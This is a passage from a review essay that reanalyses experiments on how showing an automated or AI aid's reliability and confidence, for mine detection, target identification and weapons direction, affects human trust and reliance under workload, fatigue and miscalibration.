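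When a rectangle appears, the operator needs to know how likely it is to contain a mine, which a false alarm rate does not show. The next table gives this probability, calculated from the number of images the aid marked.

| | Lower false alarm rate | Higher false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Images without a mine marked | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| A "mine" cue is right | 87% | 79% |
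| No cue is right | 80% | 88% |

At the higher false alarm rate, the students should have trusted a rectangle less and an unmarked image more, but they could not have worked this out from what they heard. The script gave the false alarm rate as 12 or 24 percent "of the trials", but those were percentages of the images without a mine, and the true shares of all trials were 6 and 12 percent. A student who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were. Even with the correct number of mines found, that student would have put the reliability of a rectangle at 76 or 65 percent.

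As printed, the script also states that the aid may detect "fewer" mines at the higher setting, when it detected more. The error may be only in the paper and not in what students heard. If students did hear "fewer", the informed group had a reason to distrust unmarked images in the block where those images were least likely to contain a mine.

### Is a steady bias the right one?

Knocton and colleagues regarded the informed students' steady bias as an improvement, because the share of images with mines had not changed, so the students had no reason to answer "mine" more often. The argument is incomplete, since a good user should respond to changes in how informative the aid's cues are. Whether doing so leaves the overall bias steady depends on the user's own skill.

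This example assumes a user with a d′ of 2, who would be right 84 percent of the time alone, as the students were in their second unaided block. It also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad and that the user's impressions are independent of the aid's.

| | c at the lower rate | c at the higher rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user, after a "mine" cue | −0.94 | −0.66 | |
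| Ideal user, after no cue | +0.69 | +1.01 | |
| Ideal user, all images together | +0.02 | −0.03 | 90% |
| User who ignores the aid | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| User who copies the aid | +0.20 | −0.29 | 83% |

At the higher rate, the ideal user becomes more cautious about rectangles and more willing to dismiss unmarked images. A smaller share of the rectangles leads to a "mine" answer, but there are more rectangles, so the bias over all images hardly changes. The informed students' steady bias is therefore what calibrated reliance would look like for people of this skill. The uninformed students' shift of 0.11 was probably too large, though much smaller than the 0.49 shift that copying the aid would have produced.

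But a user who ignores the aid has an equally steady bias. The students' accuracy with the aid was far below 90 percent, so the informed group had certainly not become ideal users. They may have discounted the rectangles after hearing about the false alarms, which would fit their steady bias but not their higher trust. The overall score is not enough to tell whether they did. An analyst would have to calculate bias separately for marked and unmarked images, and the experiment had few trials for that, since each student saw only six false rectangles at the lower rate.

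A steady bias would be right for an expert, but a weaker user who kept one would be relying on the aid too little. Someone with a d′ of 1 is right only 69 percent of the time without the aid, about as often as the students were in their first block. That person should rely on the aid much more heavily, and the ideal overall c would then move from +0.10 to −0.15 as the false alarm rate rises.

Knocton and colleagues suggested that future studies tell operators a cue's predictive value, meaning how often it is right, instead of the aid's error rates. The laboratory values, 87 and 79 percent, would be easy to act on but far too high at sea, where mines are rare. If one image in a hundred contains a mine, 10,000 images include 100 mines. At the lower setting, the aid marks 78 of them along with 1,188 harmless images, so its rectangles are right 6 percent of the time. At the higher setting, it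 marks 90 mines and 2,376 harmless images, so its rectangles are right less than 4 percent of the time.

The error rates can stay the same when mines become rarer, as long as the seafloor and the sonar do not change, but an operator cannot easily base a decision on them. The operator can use the predictive value to decide what to do with a rectangle, but someone has to recalculate it for each area. A planning team could do that before a mission, using the error rates and a rough estimate of how common mines are, and give the operator a range if the estimate is poor.

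## Time pressure, second tasks and fatigue, 2002 to 2025

Most of the participants described so far had only one task. A soldier on patrol also has to listen to the radio and keep track of his comrades, and he may have been awake all night. In those conditions, he might not read reliability information that helps a volunteer at a quiet desk.

Researchers have made opposite predictions about how showing an aid's reliability affects busy users. One is that a busy user may have no attention left for the reliability reading, and so follow the aid every time or ignore it every time. *Attentional Selection and Allocation to Alarm Signals in Complex Environments* (2025) describes how people who do one continuous task while watching for alarms have to share limited attention between the two, and often cannot redirect it effectively when an alarm appears. The other prediction is that a good display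 may save effort by showing the user which messages need checking. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) expected workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, because the operator has to read it, but thought that integrated displays might reduce it.

A simple calculation shows how both predictions could be right. Suppose an aid gives 200 messages, half of a kind that is right 96 percent of the time and half of a kind that is right 64 percent of the time, so 40 messages are wrong. The user catches any wrong message he checks, but has time to check only some. Without a display, he picks messages at random. With one, he checks the less reliable kind first.

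| Time available | Errors left, no display | Errors left, display read at a glance | Errors left, slower display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 checks | 36 | 33 | 40 |
| 50 checks | 30 | 22 | 29 |
| 100 checks | 20 | 4 | 11 |
| 150 checks | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 200 checks | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Reading the slower display takes a tenth as long as checking a message, and the user reads it every time.*

The slower display makes the busiest user worse off because reading it takes all the time he had for checking messages. A user with more time benefits from it, and either display helps most when he can check about half of the messages. An experiment that compared only very light and very heavy workloads could therefore miss the benefit.

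### What a decisive experiment needs

To settle the question, an experimenter would need to show the aid's reliability to one group but not another, and test both under low and high workload. The experimenter would also need to vary the aid's actual reliability and compare people's reliance with the optimum, calculated separately for each workload.

The optimum changes because a busy soldier is also worse at telling friend from enemy by eye, and so should rely more on the aid. When the reliability of "unknown" rises from 67 to 80 percent, the shooter in the earlier examples should lower his threshold by 0.46 if his d′ is 1.5, but by 0.69 if a second task has cut it to 1.0. A shooter who lowers it by 0.46 in both conditions seems unaffected by the second task, but when busy he makes only two thirds of the optimal adjustment.

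A user who makes poor use of reliability information may not have noticed it, which a recall question or an eye tracker could reveal. He may also have noticed it but not used it, so that he can say how often the aid is right but shoots the same way at every level of reliability. Or he may use it crudely, for example by obeying the aid completely above some level of reliability and ignoring it below. To detect crude use, the experimenter needs the same person's decisions at several levels of reliability.

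No combat identification study appears to have met all these conditions. The Toronto researchers treated short viewing times as a form of workload in their second display experiment, but they were comparing displays with one another.

### A warning under light and heavy load

*Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002) came closest to the ideal design, although the task was to direct aircraft, not identify them. Forty US Air Force graduate students and officer cadets each played a weapons director on a radar aircraft, sending fighters against an attacking force. They could accept the system's recommended moves or replace them with their own.

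Before the final session, half of the participants read that an electronic attack had made the recommendations about 15 percent less effective and reliable. Half had a light load, and the others had about two and a half times as many aircraft to handle. There were ten people in each combination of message and load.

| | Recommendations accepted | Trust afterwards, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Light load, no warning | 82% | 4.7 |
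| Light load, warning | 42% | 3.5 |
| Heavy load, no warning | 84% | 4.9 |
| Heavy load, warning | 62% | 3.4 |

The warning lowered acceptance by 41 percentage points under the light load and by 22 under the heavy one. Trust fell at least as much under the heavy load, and everyone who had read the warning later answered a question about the attack correctly. Participants under the heavy load had evidently understood and believed the warning, but it lowered their acceptance only about half as much.

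That difference is less certain than Daly's account implies. Daly compared the groups in pairs but did not test whether the effect of the warning depended on the load. The group means and error variance give a p-value of about 0.055 for that test, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The busy participants may also have had a good reason to keep accepting recommendations. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and careful positioning, while a single menu item accepted every current recommendation at once. With so many aircraft to direct, a slightly worse recommendation could easily be better than a move made too late. The group with the light load rejected more than half of the recommendations because of a 15 percent loss in reliability. That looks like an overreaction, and if it was, the busy group's response was more appropriate.

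The experiment cannot settle this, because the warning was false. Daly's computers were not powerful enough to alter the recommendations during the session, so the recommendations were as good as before and participants lost nothing by continuing to accept them. Acceptance rates also do not show whether participants rejected the worst recommendations or rejected some regardless of quality.

Daly also describes a 2001 study by Fields, in which participants in a command and control simulation could contact another source to verify suspicious information. Some said they had been too busy to do so, and others had forgotten that they could. Operators may also forget a warning given in a briefing, or be too busy to act on it, once the work begins. Daly suggested putting signs of uncertainty on the screen to remind the operator, but did not test the idea.

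### Students who knew the figure

*The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding* (Lehman, 2019) describes an experiment in which all 61 students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target while searching pictures of terrain for a tank, with 15 seconds for each picture. An aid advised "Tank Present" or "Tank Absent". Lehman told one group that the aid had been right 60 percent of the time and the other group 90 percent, and the aid's accuracy in the experiment matched what each group was told. Students could answer for themselves or hand the decision to the aid, which then decided for the rest of that block of five pictures.

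Before they started, 91.5 percent of the students could repeat the figure. Students also trusted the better aid more, at 9.5 on a scale of 1 to 12, compared with 6.9 for the other aid. Yet those with the better aid did not hand over the task detectably more often. Only 26 of the 61 ever did so. Across both groups, students got about 79 percent of the pictures right, so those with the 90 percent aid would probably have done better to hand over everything and concentrate on the joystick. At least once, 22 students let the time run out, and one of them explained that handing over "felt like giving up".

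People can rely on an aid without handing the task over to it. In a questionnaire afterwards, 32 students said they had used the aid's recommendations while keeping the decision for themselves. Those who trusted the aid more agreed with it more often, with a correlation of about 0.6. The reliability figure, which people seemed to notice but not use, may therefore have influenced their answers without making them give up control. Comparing how often the two groups agreed with the aid would help to show whether it did.

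At least part of the difference in trust between the groups seems to have come from watching the aid perform, and the figure may not have been the main source of this difference, either. Students learned after each answer whether it was right, and the gap widened over the twelve blocks.

Lehman also varied how much the aid explained itself. It gave no reasons in some blocks, and two or four lines of text in others, such as a statement that the traffic resembled hostile movements. The added text had no clear effect on trust or on how often students handed over the task. One student described spending about three seconds on each quarter of the picture, which left three seconds for the joystick and the text together. About a quarter of the students failed a question about which line had not appeared, whereas fewer than a tenth had forgotten the reliability figure. The students had heard the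 figure before the work began, but had to read the explanations while watching the picture and using the joystick. That may explain the difference, but the two questions also differed in difficulty, and Lehman had no lightly loaded group for comparison.

### Confidence that changes from moment to moment

An overall reliability figure is the same for every message, so a busy operator cannot use it to decide which ones to check. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that instead showed how confident an aid currently was and how its confidence had changed over time. The aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and deal with in-flight icing. Pilots who saw this trend were better at judging when to trust the aid than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Lehman adds that participants treated the aid as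 a warning but made the final decision themselves.

This result gives some support to the idea that a good display directs attention, since a pilot dealing with ice has other things to do. But McGuirl and Sarter compared two kinds of information and did not compare levels of workload, so their result does not show whether the trend helps more or less as the pilot gets busier.

A trend display may also suit pilots better than infantrymen. Ice builds up gradually, so a pilot can check the trend line whenever he has a spare second. If the aid's confidence is falling, he can look for other evidence before it gets very low. An infantryman meets a new target each time and needs the information at the moment of decision.

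A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, might be easier to read under those conditions. It has several signals, each for a different degree of certainty. The aid in the earlier calculation would need only two, one for messages that are right 96 percent of the time and one for messages that are right 64 percent. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz described alarms of this kind in 1988, and Lehman suggested them for military operators who have to keep watching their surroundings. Detection software could drive such an alarm from its score, but a transponder aid would need outside information.

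### One sign or several

A busy user who understands how reliable the aid is still has to combine that with what he sees. Bryant studied how a second task affects the way people combine evidence when they have no aid. In each of two experiments, 48 people learned by trial and error to classify pictures of soldiers as friend or foe. The clues were uniform, helmet, rifle and face covering, and the most dependable one was right 90 percent of the time. Bryant inferred from each person's answers whether they relied on that clue alone or combined all four.

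In the second task, two digits of different sizes appeared briefly before the soldier did. After deciding whether the soldier was a friend or a foe, the participant had to recall which digit had the higher value or which was printed larger. In the first experiment, adding this task raised the average response time in the test from 0.60 to 0.86 seconds.

| Rule in the first experiment | Without the second task | With the second task |
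|---|---|---|
| Most dependable clue only | 25 people | 21 people |
| All four clues combined | 22 people | 17 people |
| No rule that Bryant could identify | 1 person | 10 people |

Bryant concluded that the second task did not affect people's choice of rule, and among those with a recognisable rule the split hardly changed. But the same 48 people took both tests, and a rise from 1 to 10 in the last row would happen by chance only about once in a hundred. The second task may have left roughly a fifth of the participants without a consistent way of deciding. This comparison was chosen after the fact, and the difference was much smaller in the second experiment, where people did the second task only while learning and the numbers were 5 and 9.

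Time pressure seems to affect people differently from a second task. In an earlier experiment by Bryant on simulated aircraft, a four-second limit led most people to guess or use a single clue, presumably because they did not have time to inspect the others. A display that requires a second look may therefore be harder to use under a deadline than alongside a second task.

People's choice of rule depended most on which clue was best. Most used the uniform alone when it was the best clue, but most combined several clues when the less conspicuous helmet was best. If the same is true of aids, a bright light on a rifle could become the only clue a soldier uses, whether or not it is reliable enough to use alone.

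Someone who relies on one source at a time would use an aid's reliability only to decide whether to follow the aid or his own eyes. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) describes a similar theory, in which people rely on an alarm system when they trust it more than themselves. The next table applies the rule to the shooter with a d′ of 1.5, who is right 77 percent of the time by eye. He meets 100 friends and 100 enemies, and both kinds of error are equally bad.

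| How he treats "unknown" | Fires at friends who give no reply, 67% aid | Fires at friends who give no reply, 80% aid | Total errors, 67% aid | Total errors, 80% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 23% | 23% | 34 | 28 |
| Obeys whichever source is more often right | 23% | 100% | 34 | 25 |
| Ideal use | 39% | 57% | 31 | 19 |

Following the crude rule leads to slightly fewer errors than ignoring the aid, but with the better aid it results in 25 friends killed instead of 6. It also shifts the response criterion too much between the two aids, whereas sluggish beta means shifting it too little.

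Averages can hide this completely. If half of a group always followed the 80 percent aid and the other half ignored it, the group would fire at about 62 percent of the friends who gave no reply. That is close to the ideal 57 percent, but no one in the group would be close to it individually.

Acceptance rates among Daly's busy participants who had read the warning varied too little for half of them to have accepted everything and the rest very little. Individuals might still have switched between accepting everything when the screen filled up and choosing carefully when it cleared.

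The recall questions in Daly's and Lehman's experiments make it unlikely that participants had missed the information about the aid's reliability, but do not show whether they had it in mind at each decision. Neither experiment can distinguish participants who did not use the information from those who used it crudely, because each participant received only one account of the aid's reliability.

### Awake for 24 hours

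Fatigue could weaken a user's judgement even without time pressure. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 36 service members trained to find threats on the sea floor. The service members searched sonar scans in four sessions, the first at seven in the morning and the last at seven the next day. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, which they accepted or rejected. They also rated their confidence in every target they reported. The software did not show its reliability or its confidence.

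| | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct circles rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Wrong circles accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the software, from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

*In the third row, 0.5 would mean that confidence was no guide to accuracy, and 1 that it was a perfect one.*

Smith and colleagues describe the operators' use of the circles as reasonably well calibrated and unaffected by fatigue. They defined perfect calibration as accepting every correct circle and rejecting every wrong one. Even an operator who relied on the software exactly as much as they should would make some of these errors, because avoiding them all also takes perfect eyesight. How much operators should have relied on the software depends on how often it was right, which the navy keeps secret.

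The evidence that operators' use of the aid stayed steady is also uneven. It is fairly good for how often they rejected correct circles, although each session had only five targets of the main type, so a single rejection moved an operator's score by at least 20 points. For how often they accepted wrong circles, the statistical analysis was inconclusive.

Operators' confidence became a poorer guide to whether a target was real. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 when rested to 2.5 the next morning, while their confidence in real targets stayed at about 3.6. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate a possible threat, so misplaced confidence can waste a mission.

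During the night, the operators' trust in the software fell and their confidence in their own false alarms rose, yet they did not reject correct circles more often. This is not what we would expect if people relied on an aid whenever they trusted it more than themselves. Similarly, the Toronto researchers had found that changing how their simulated aid worked altered trust but generally not reliance. The fall in trust may not have come from fatigue, since the operators had also spent more time with the software by the last session.

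These results do not show that the software kept the operators' performance steady. It did not improve their detection when they were rested, and they had no night session without it for comparison. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, operators without the software also kept up their performance during a night awake.

Operators can be tired without being busy. These operators had up to three hours for each search and no second task, and by the last morning they were finishing in 73 minutes on average, compared with 103 when rested. Smith and colleagues leave open whether showing the software's confidence in each circle would help. The operators would have had time to read such a figure, and they might have needed it more as the night went on and they became worse at sensing their own mistakes.

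## Confidence labels on AI advice, 2022 to 2026

A new AI system may not have a reliability figure to display. Its users may know only that it has passed its tests, or that testing is still under way. In two linked survey experiments, researchers examined whether such a description changes how far people follow the AI's advice about a target. Other researchers have labeled each piece of advice with the AI's confidence, in words or as a percentage.

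### An adviser still in testing

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had to check the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail against a guide. They first practised on five pictures with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right.

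Ten more pictures followed, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five were easier, with features only partly hidden. In the harder five, one feature could be hidden completely. After the participant answered, a message gave the opinion of a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It described some teammates as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" and others as "still undergoing testing". The participant then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

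Horowitz and Kahn call these the high-confidence and low-confidence conditions, but both labels described the adviser's history rather than its certainty about the aeroplane in the picture. They were therefore closer to a vague form of disclosure than to aid confidence.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The better label raised this rate by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The label had more effect on people who had done well in practice. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after advice from an AI labeled as well tested and 16 percent after advice from one labeled as still in testing. People with low scores changed their answers about equally often with either AI.

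That difference makes sense. The average participant got 53 percent of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance. Accurate participants need a good reason to follow advice they disagree with, but someone who is guessing should take advice from anyone who does better than chance, so it matters little to them whether the adviser has finished its tests.

### Cadets and students

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

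| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The label nearly doubled the cadets' rate of switching but had no detectable effect on the public's. Kahn and colleagues tested each group separately, which does not show that the groups responded differently. A direct comparison of the published rates gives a p-value of about 0.01. This is somewhat too low, because the test treats every round as independent, although each cadet contributed about nine. Still, the cadets probably paid more attention to the label than the public did. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to either group.

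The paper's summary table gives switching rates of 14 percent of advised rounds for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, about twice the rates in the text. The paper does not explain the difference. The 23 percent figure equals the average in the original nine-country survey, so the rates in the text may count only some of the switches. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public, but the paper compares labels using only the rates in the text.

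### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Kahn and colleagues next looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves. They report that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent, and that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 percent of trials.

The percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, so about half of those rounds had no wrong advice to follow. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. The cadets still did much better than the public, but their estimated rate was about twice the headline figure.

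The 45 percent figure is harder to defend. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so it appears to count participants as rejecting correct advice when they were right at first and the adviser agreed, even though they had no reason to change their answer. A cadet who was right first time on 77 percent of pictures and accepted every correction he needed would still have a "rejection" rate of 38.5 percent.

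The published counts allow a rough estimate of the real refusals.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Of these, probably agreed with the AI already | about 200 | about 410 |
| Probably refused a correction they needed | about 30 of 60 | about 300 of 380 |

*The last two rows assume that half of the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in practice.*

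On this estimate, cadets who had made a mistake refused the AI's correction about half of the time, and members of the public about four fifths of the time. The exact shares are uncertain because participants had less time than in practice and saw less of the aeroplane. But if the cadets were more accurate to begin with, more of their "rejections" must have been agreements. Cadets were therefore probably better than the public at accepting help when they needed it, despite the equal percentages. Those percentages also cannot support the paper's finding that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

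### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in the AI was better calibrated, but their design can't show this because the experimenters decided whether the advice was right separately from the label. The advice was right about half of the time whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing. With only two possible answers, that is no better than chance. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands could measure calibration in their disclosure experiment because their aid was more reliable in some blocks than in others.

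The best policy was to ignore the adviser. The cadets came closer to this than the public did, but they moved away from it when they read that the adviser was well tested, because they then switched more often. This was reasonable, since someone who believes such a label should give the advice more weight, but it did not make the cadets more accurate.

The cadets may also have resisted wrong advice because they were better at the task. People who can't tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong should defer only to an adviser who is right more often than they are, so someone who is right 52 percent of the time should defer to almost any adviser, and someone who is right 77 percent of the time should defer to fewer. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60 percent lower. However, the practice scores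 came from only five pictures, which is too few to measure skill well, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

The groups also differed in other ways. The surveys were three years apart, and far more people had used AI tools by the time of the second. The cadets all attended one American academy and earned a little course credit, while the public came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model does not support this, because participants' background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, a linear model could have missed a curved relationship like the one in the larger survey, where switching after AI advice rose from 20 percent among people with the least AI background to 25 percent in the middle, then fell to 16 percent among those with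 the most.

The cadets received advice in a short message that they could not question, although Defense One (2026) described the adviser as a chatbot. The article reported that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust the adviser when it was mistaken.

People may follow worthless advice much more readily when they cannot check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants saw eight images, each for about two thirds of a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of the images. A robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answers 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. Those who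 kept their first answer had been more confident in it (66 on a scale of 0 to 100) than those who changed it (49). Participants who doubted their answer could not look at the image again, whereas those in the aeroplane task could compare the picture with the guide again.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, found a similar weakness in a simulated drone flight with poor visibility. An AI marked each object red for a target or blue for a non-target, and the 17 participants knew that it made mistakes. Participants classified 87 to 90 percent of objects correctly when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they classified 50 percent correctly with an instant marker and 61 percent with a delayed one. Baker and colleagues attribute this difference to timing, but the faster AI was also less accurate, so the effects of timing and AI accuracy are hard to separate.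 The markers did not show how confident the AI was, and the study did not test whether showing this would have helped.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), another military study, seems to point the other way. Its researchers, publishing in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the soldiers in the study were sceptical of the AI's advice, especially when the stakes were high, but this aversion shifted once the system offered explanations. The study is probably better evidence about military users than a survey of cadets because the replica was so close to a real system. Warning a group like this that the AI might be wrong could do harm by making them even less willing to accept good advice.

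### "Somewhat" and "highly" confident

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) studied confidence labels that had precise meanings and could change with each recommendation. On each trial, 131 students looked at a tactical map and chose one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. A program recommended one of them and was right 75 percent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They had learned in training that these words meant 60 and 90 percent confidence, and the recommendations were right at exactly those rates.

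| | "Somewhat" confident | "Highly" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 60% | 90% |
| Right recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Ideal bias | −0.22 | −1.22 |

*A negative c here means a readiness to accept the recommendation. The ideal values follow from the students' sensitivity and assume that both kinds of error are equally bad.*

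The students shifted their bias between the two labels by less than a third of the ideal amount. Their bias was almost exactly right for the weaker label but far too cautious for the stronger one. Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement, because each half of the experiment contained only five wrong recommendations with the stronger label. Even so, the students chose correctly on about 88 percent of the "highly confident" trials, and would have reached 90 percent by accepting every recommendation on those trials without looking.

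Overall, students with the labels did no better than students without them. The labels had little room to help, because at this level of skill an ideal user would be right on about 86 percent of trials without them and 88 percent with them. The students were already right on about 84 percent without the labels, and an experiment of this size could easily miss an improvement of one or two points. Confidence labels should help more when users are poor judges of the case, as a soldier at dusk would be.

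The students did improve when the program showed its working. In half of the trials, they could see how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. Their sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and they decided faster. A student who saw that the program had not taken the rain into account knew why its advice might be wrong, which the label "somewhat confident" did not explain. For a combat aid, the equivalent might be to show which parts of a uniform or weapon the software had matched. The drawback was that the extra detail also made students more inclined to agree with the program. They accepted more of its right recommendations but rejected no more of the wrong ones.

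Outside the military, *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports the same trade-off between errors. People who saw an AI's confidence over-relied on it less often but under-relied on it more often, and their performance did not improve. People whose self-confidence did not match their accuracy also relied on the AI inappropriately more often, whether or not the AI's own confidence was accurate. A user choosing between his own answer and the AI's needs to know how good both are, but a confidence label covers only the AI's.

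### Uncertain identities on a map

Unlike a rifleman, who judges one figure at a time, a commander may look at a map with dozens of symbols identified by software. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compares two ways of showing how uncertain those identities are. One display gave the probabilities in a text label beside each target, while the other showed each target as a dot and gave the probabilities only when the user hovered over it. The researchers ran a simulated battle on the map and paused it at decision points to test what users knew.

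Users were better informed with the labels, which they could read without doing anything. The sample was small, and Lehman's students had shown that people can know a probability without acting on it. But the result fits earlier experiments, in which busy operators often did not seek out information they had to ask for. If hovering over a dot takes two seconds, a commander needs a minute to check thirty dots, and some identities may have changed by then.

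Labels take up space, so dozens of them could hide the map. Text can also get in the way when it adds nothing new, as may have happened when Finger and Bisantz put numbers beside their degraded icons. The labels on the map, however, showed information that was otherwise hidden. A mixed design that shows a label only where the identity is doubtful enough to affect a decision might work better than either.

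Chung and Wark's review for DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, found that animated displays of uncertainty generally led to poorer decisions than static ones. This may help explain why soldiers gained so little from the threat estimate that Gardony and colleagues tested, which changed ten times a second. Gardony's team based it on a technique that shows uncertainty as a series of samples, because earlier research had found that people read such a series more accurately than error bars. But reading a series takes time, and the soldiers answered in about three seconds.

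Hiding the details until a user asks for them lets researchers record when the user wanted to check the system, which a questionnaire at the end of a session cannot do. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, participants worked with a simulated system that reported whether satellite data showed troops. They could accept the report or review it, and they saw three pieces of the data and the system's confidence only if they chose to review.

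### When the displayed confidence is wrong

All of these designs depend on the software's confidence scores being accurate. Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues gave 184 people an AI adviser for logic puzzles and found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20 percent. But confidence scores are often higher or lower than the software's record justifies, and a combat aid may be used with uniforms, weather and terrain that its developers never tested.

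*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when an AI's stated confidence is higher or lower than its accuracy. In the first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60 percent for one group, 70 percent for another and 80 percent for the third.

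The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the confidence figures were accurate, but by only 7.2 points when they were inflated and 6.5 when they were understated. People who saw inflated confidence adopted wrong advice more often, with a misuse rate of 41 percent instead of 28. People who saw understated confidence rejected more good advice. Only about a quarter of the participants in either group noticed that the figures were wrong, even after practicing with the AI on other photographs. Like the Toronto participants, they had seen too few cases to judge reliability well.

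A ten-point error in the stated confidence could mainly change who gets hurt, rather than how many mistakes a soldier makes. Suppose software marks 100 figures as hostile with 80 percent confidence, but only 70 of them are enemies. The shooter from the earlier examples, with a d′ of 1.5 and equal costs for both errors, sets his threshold for 80 percent. He fires at about 17 of the 30 friends and lets about 3 enemies go. With the correct figure, he would fire at about 13 friends and let about 7 enemies go. The wrong figure therefore puts about four more friends under fire, but he makes about 20 errors either way, so a test that counted only correct decisions would barely detect the fault.

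A shooter who responds weakly to the 80 percent figure would be partly protected, because he would not lower his threshold as far as it suggests. Designers can't rely on that protection, because inflated confidence harmed the participants in the city experiment even if they did not follow it perfectly.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had another 126 people practise with the same three versions of the AI, but told them whether its confidence was too high, too low or about right. Participants also saw whether each practice answer was correct and how well the AI had done overall. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, and those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the correct ones. Their final results did not improve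 significantly.

A user who knows that a confidence figure is too high may still not know what the correct figure is. The volunteers with the delayed map had a similar difficulty, since they knew about a fault but had no simple rule for correcting it. A developer with enough test results can correct the figure before it is displayed. If the software's identifications with a raw score of 80 have been right only 70 percent of the time, the screen can show 70 percent instead. The correction needs checking again whenever the software is used in a new place or against a new enemy, which is also when there are fewest confirmed identifications to check it against.
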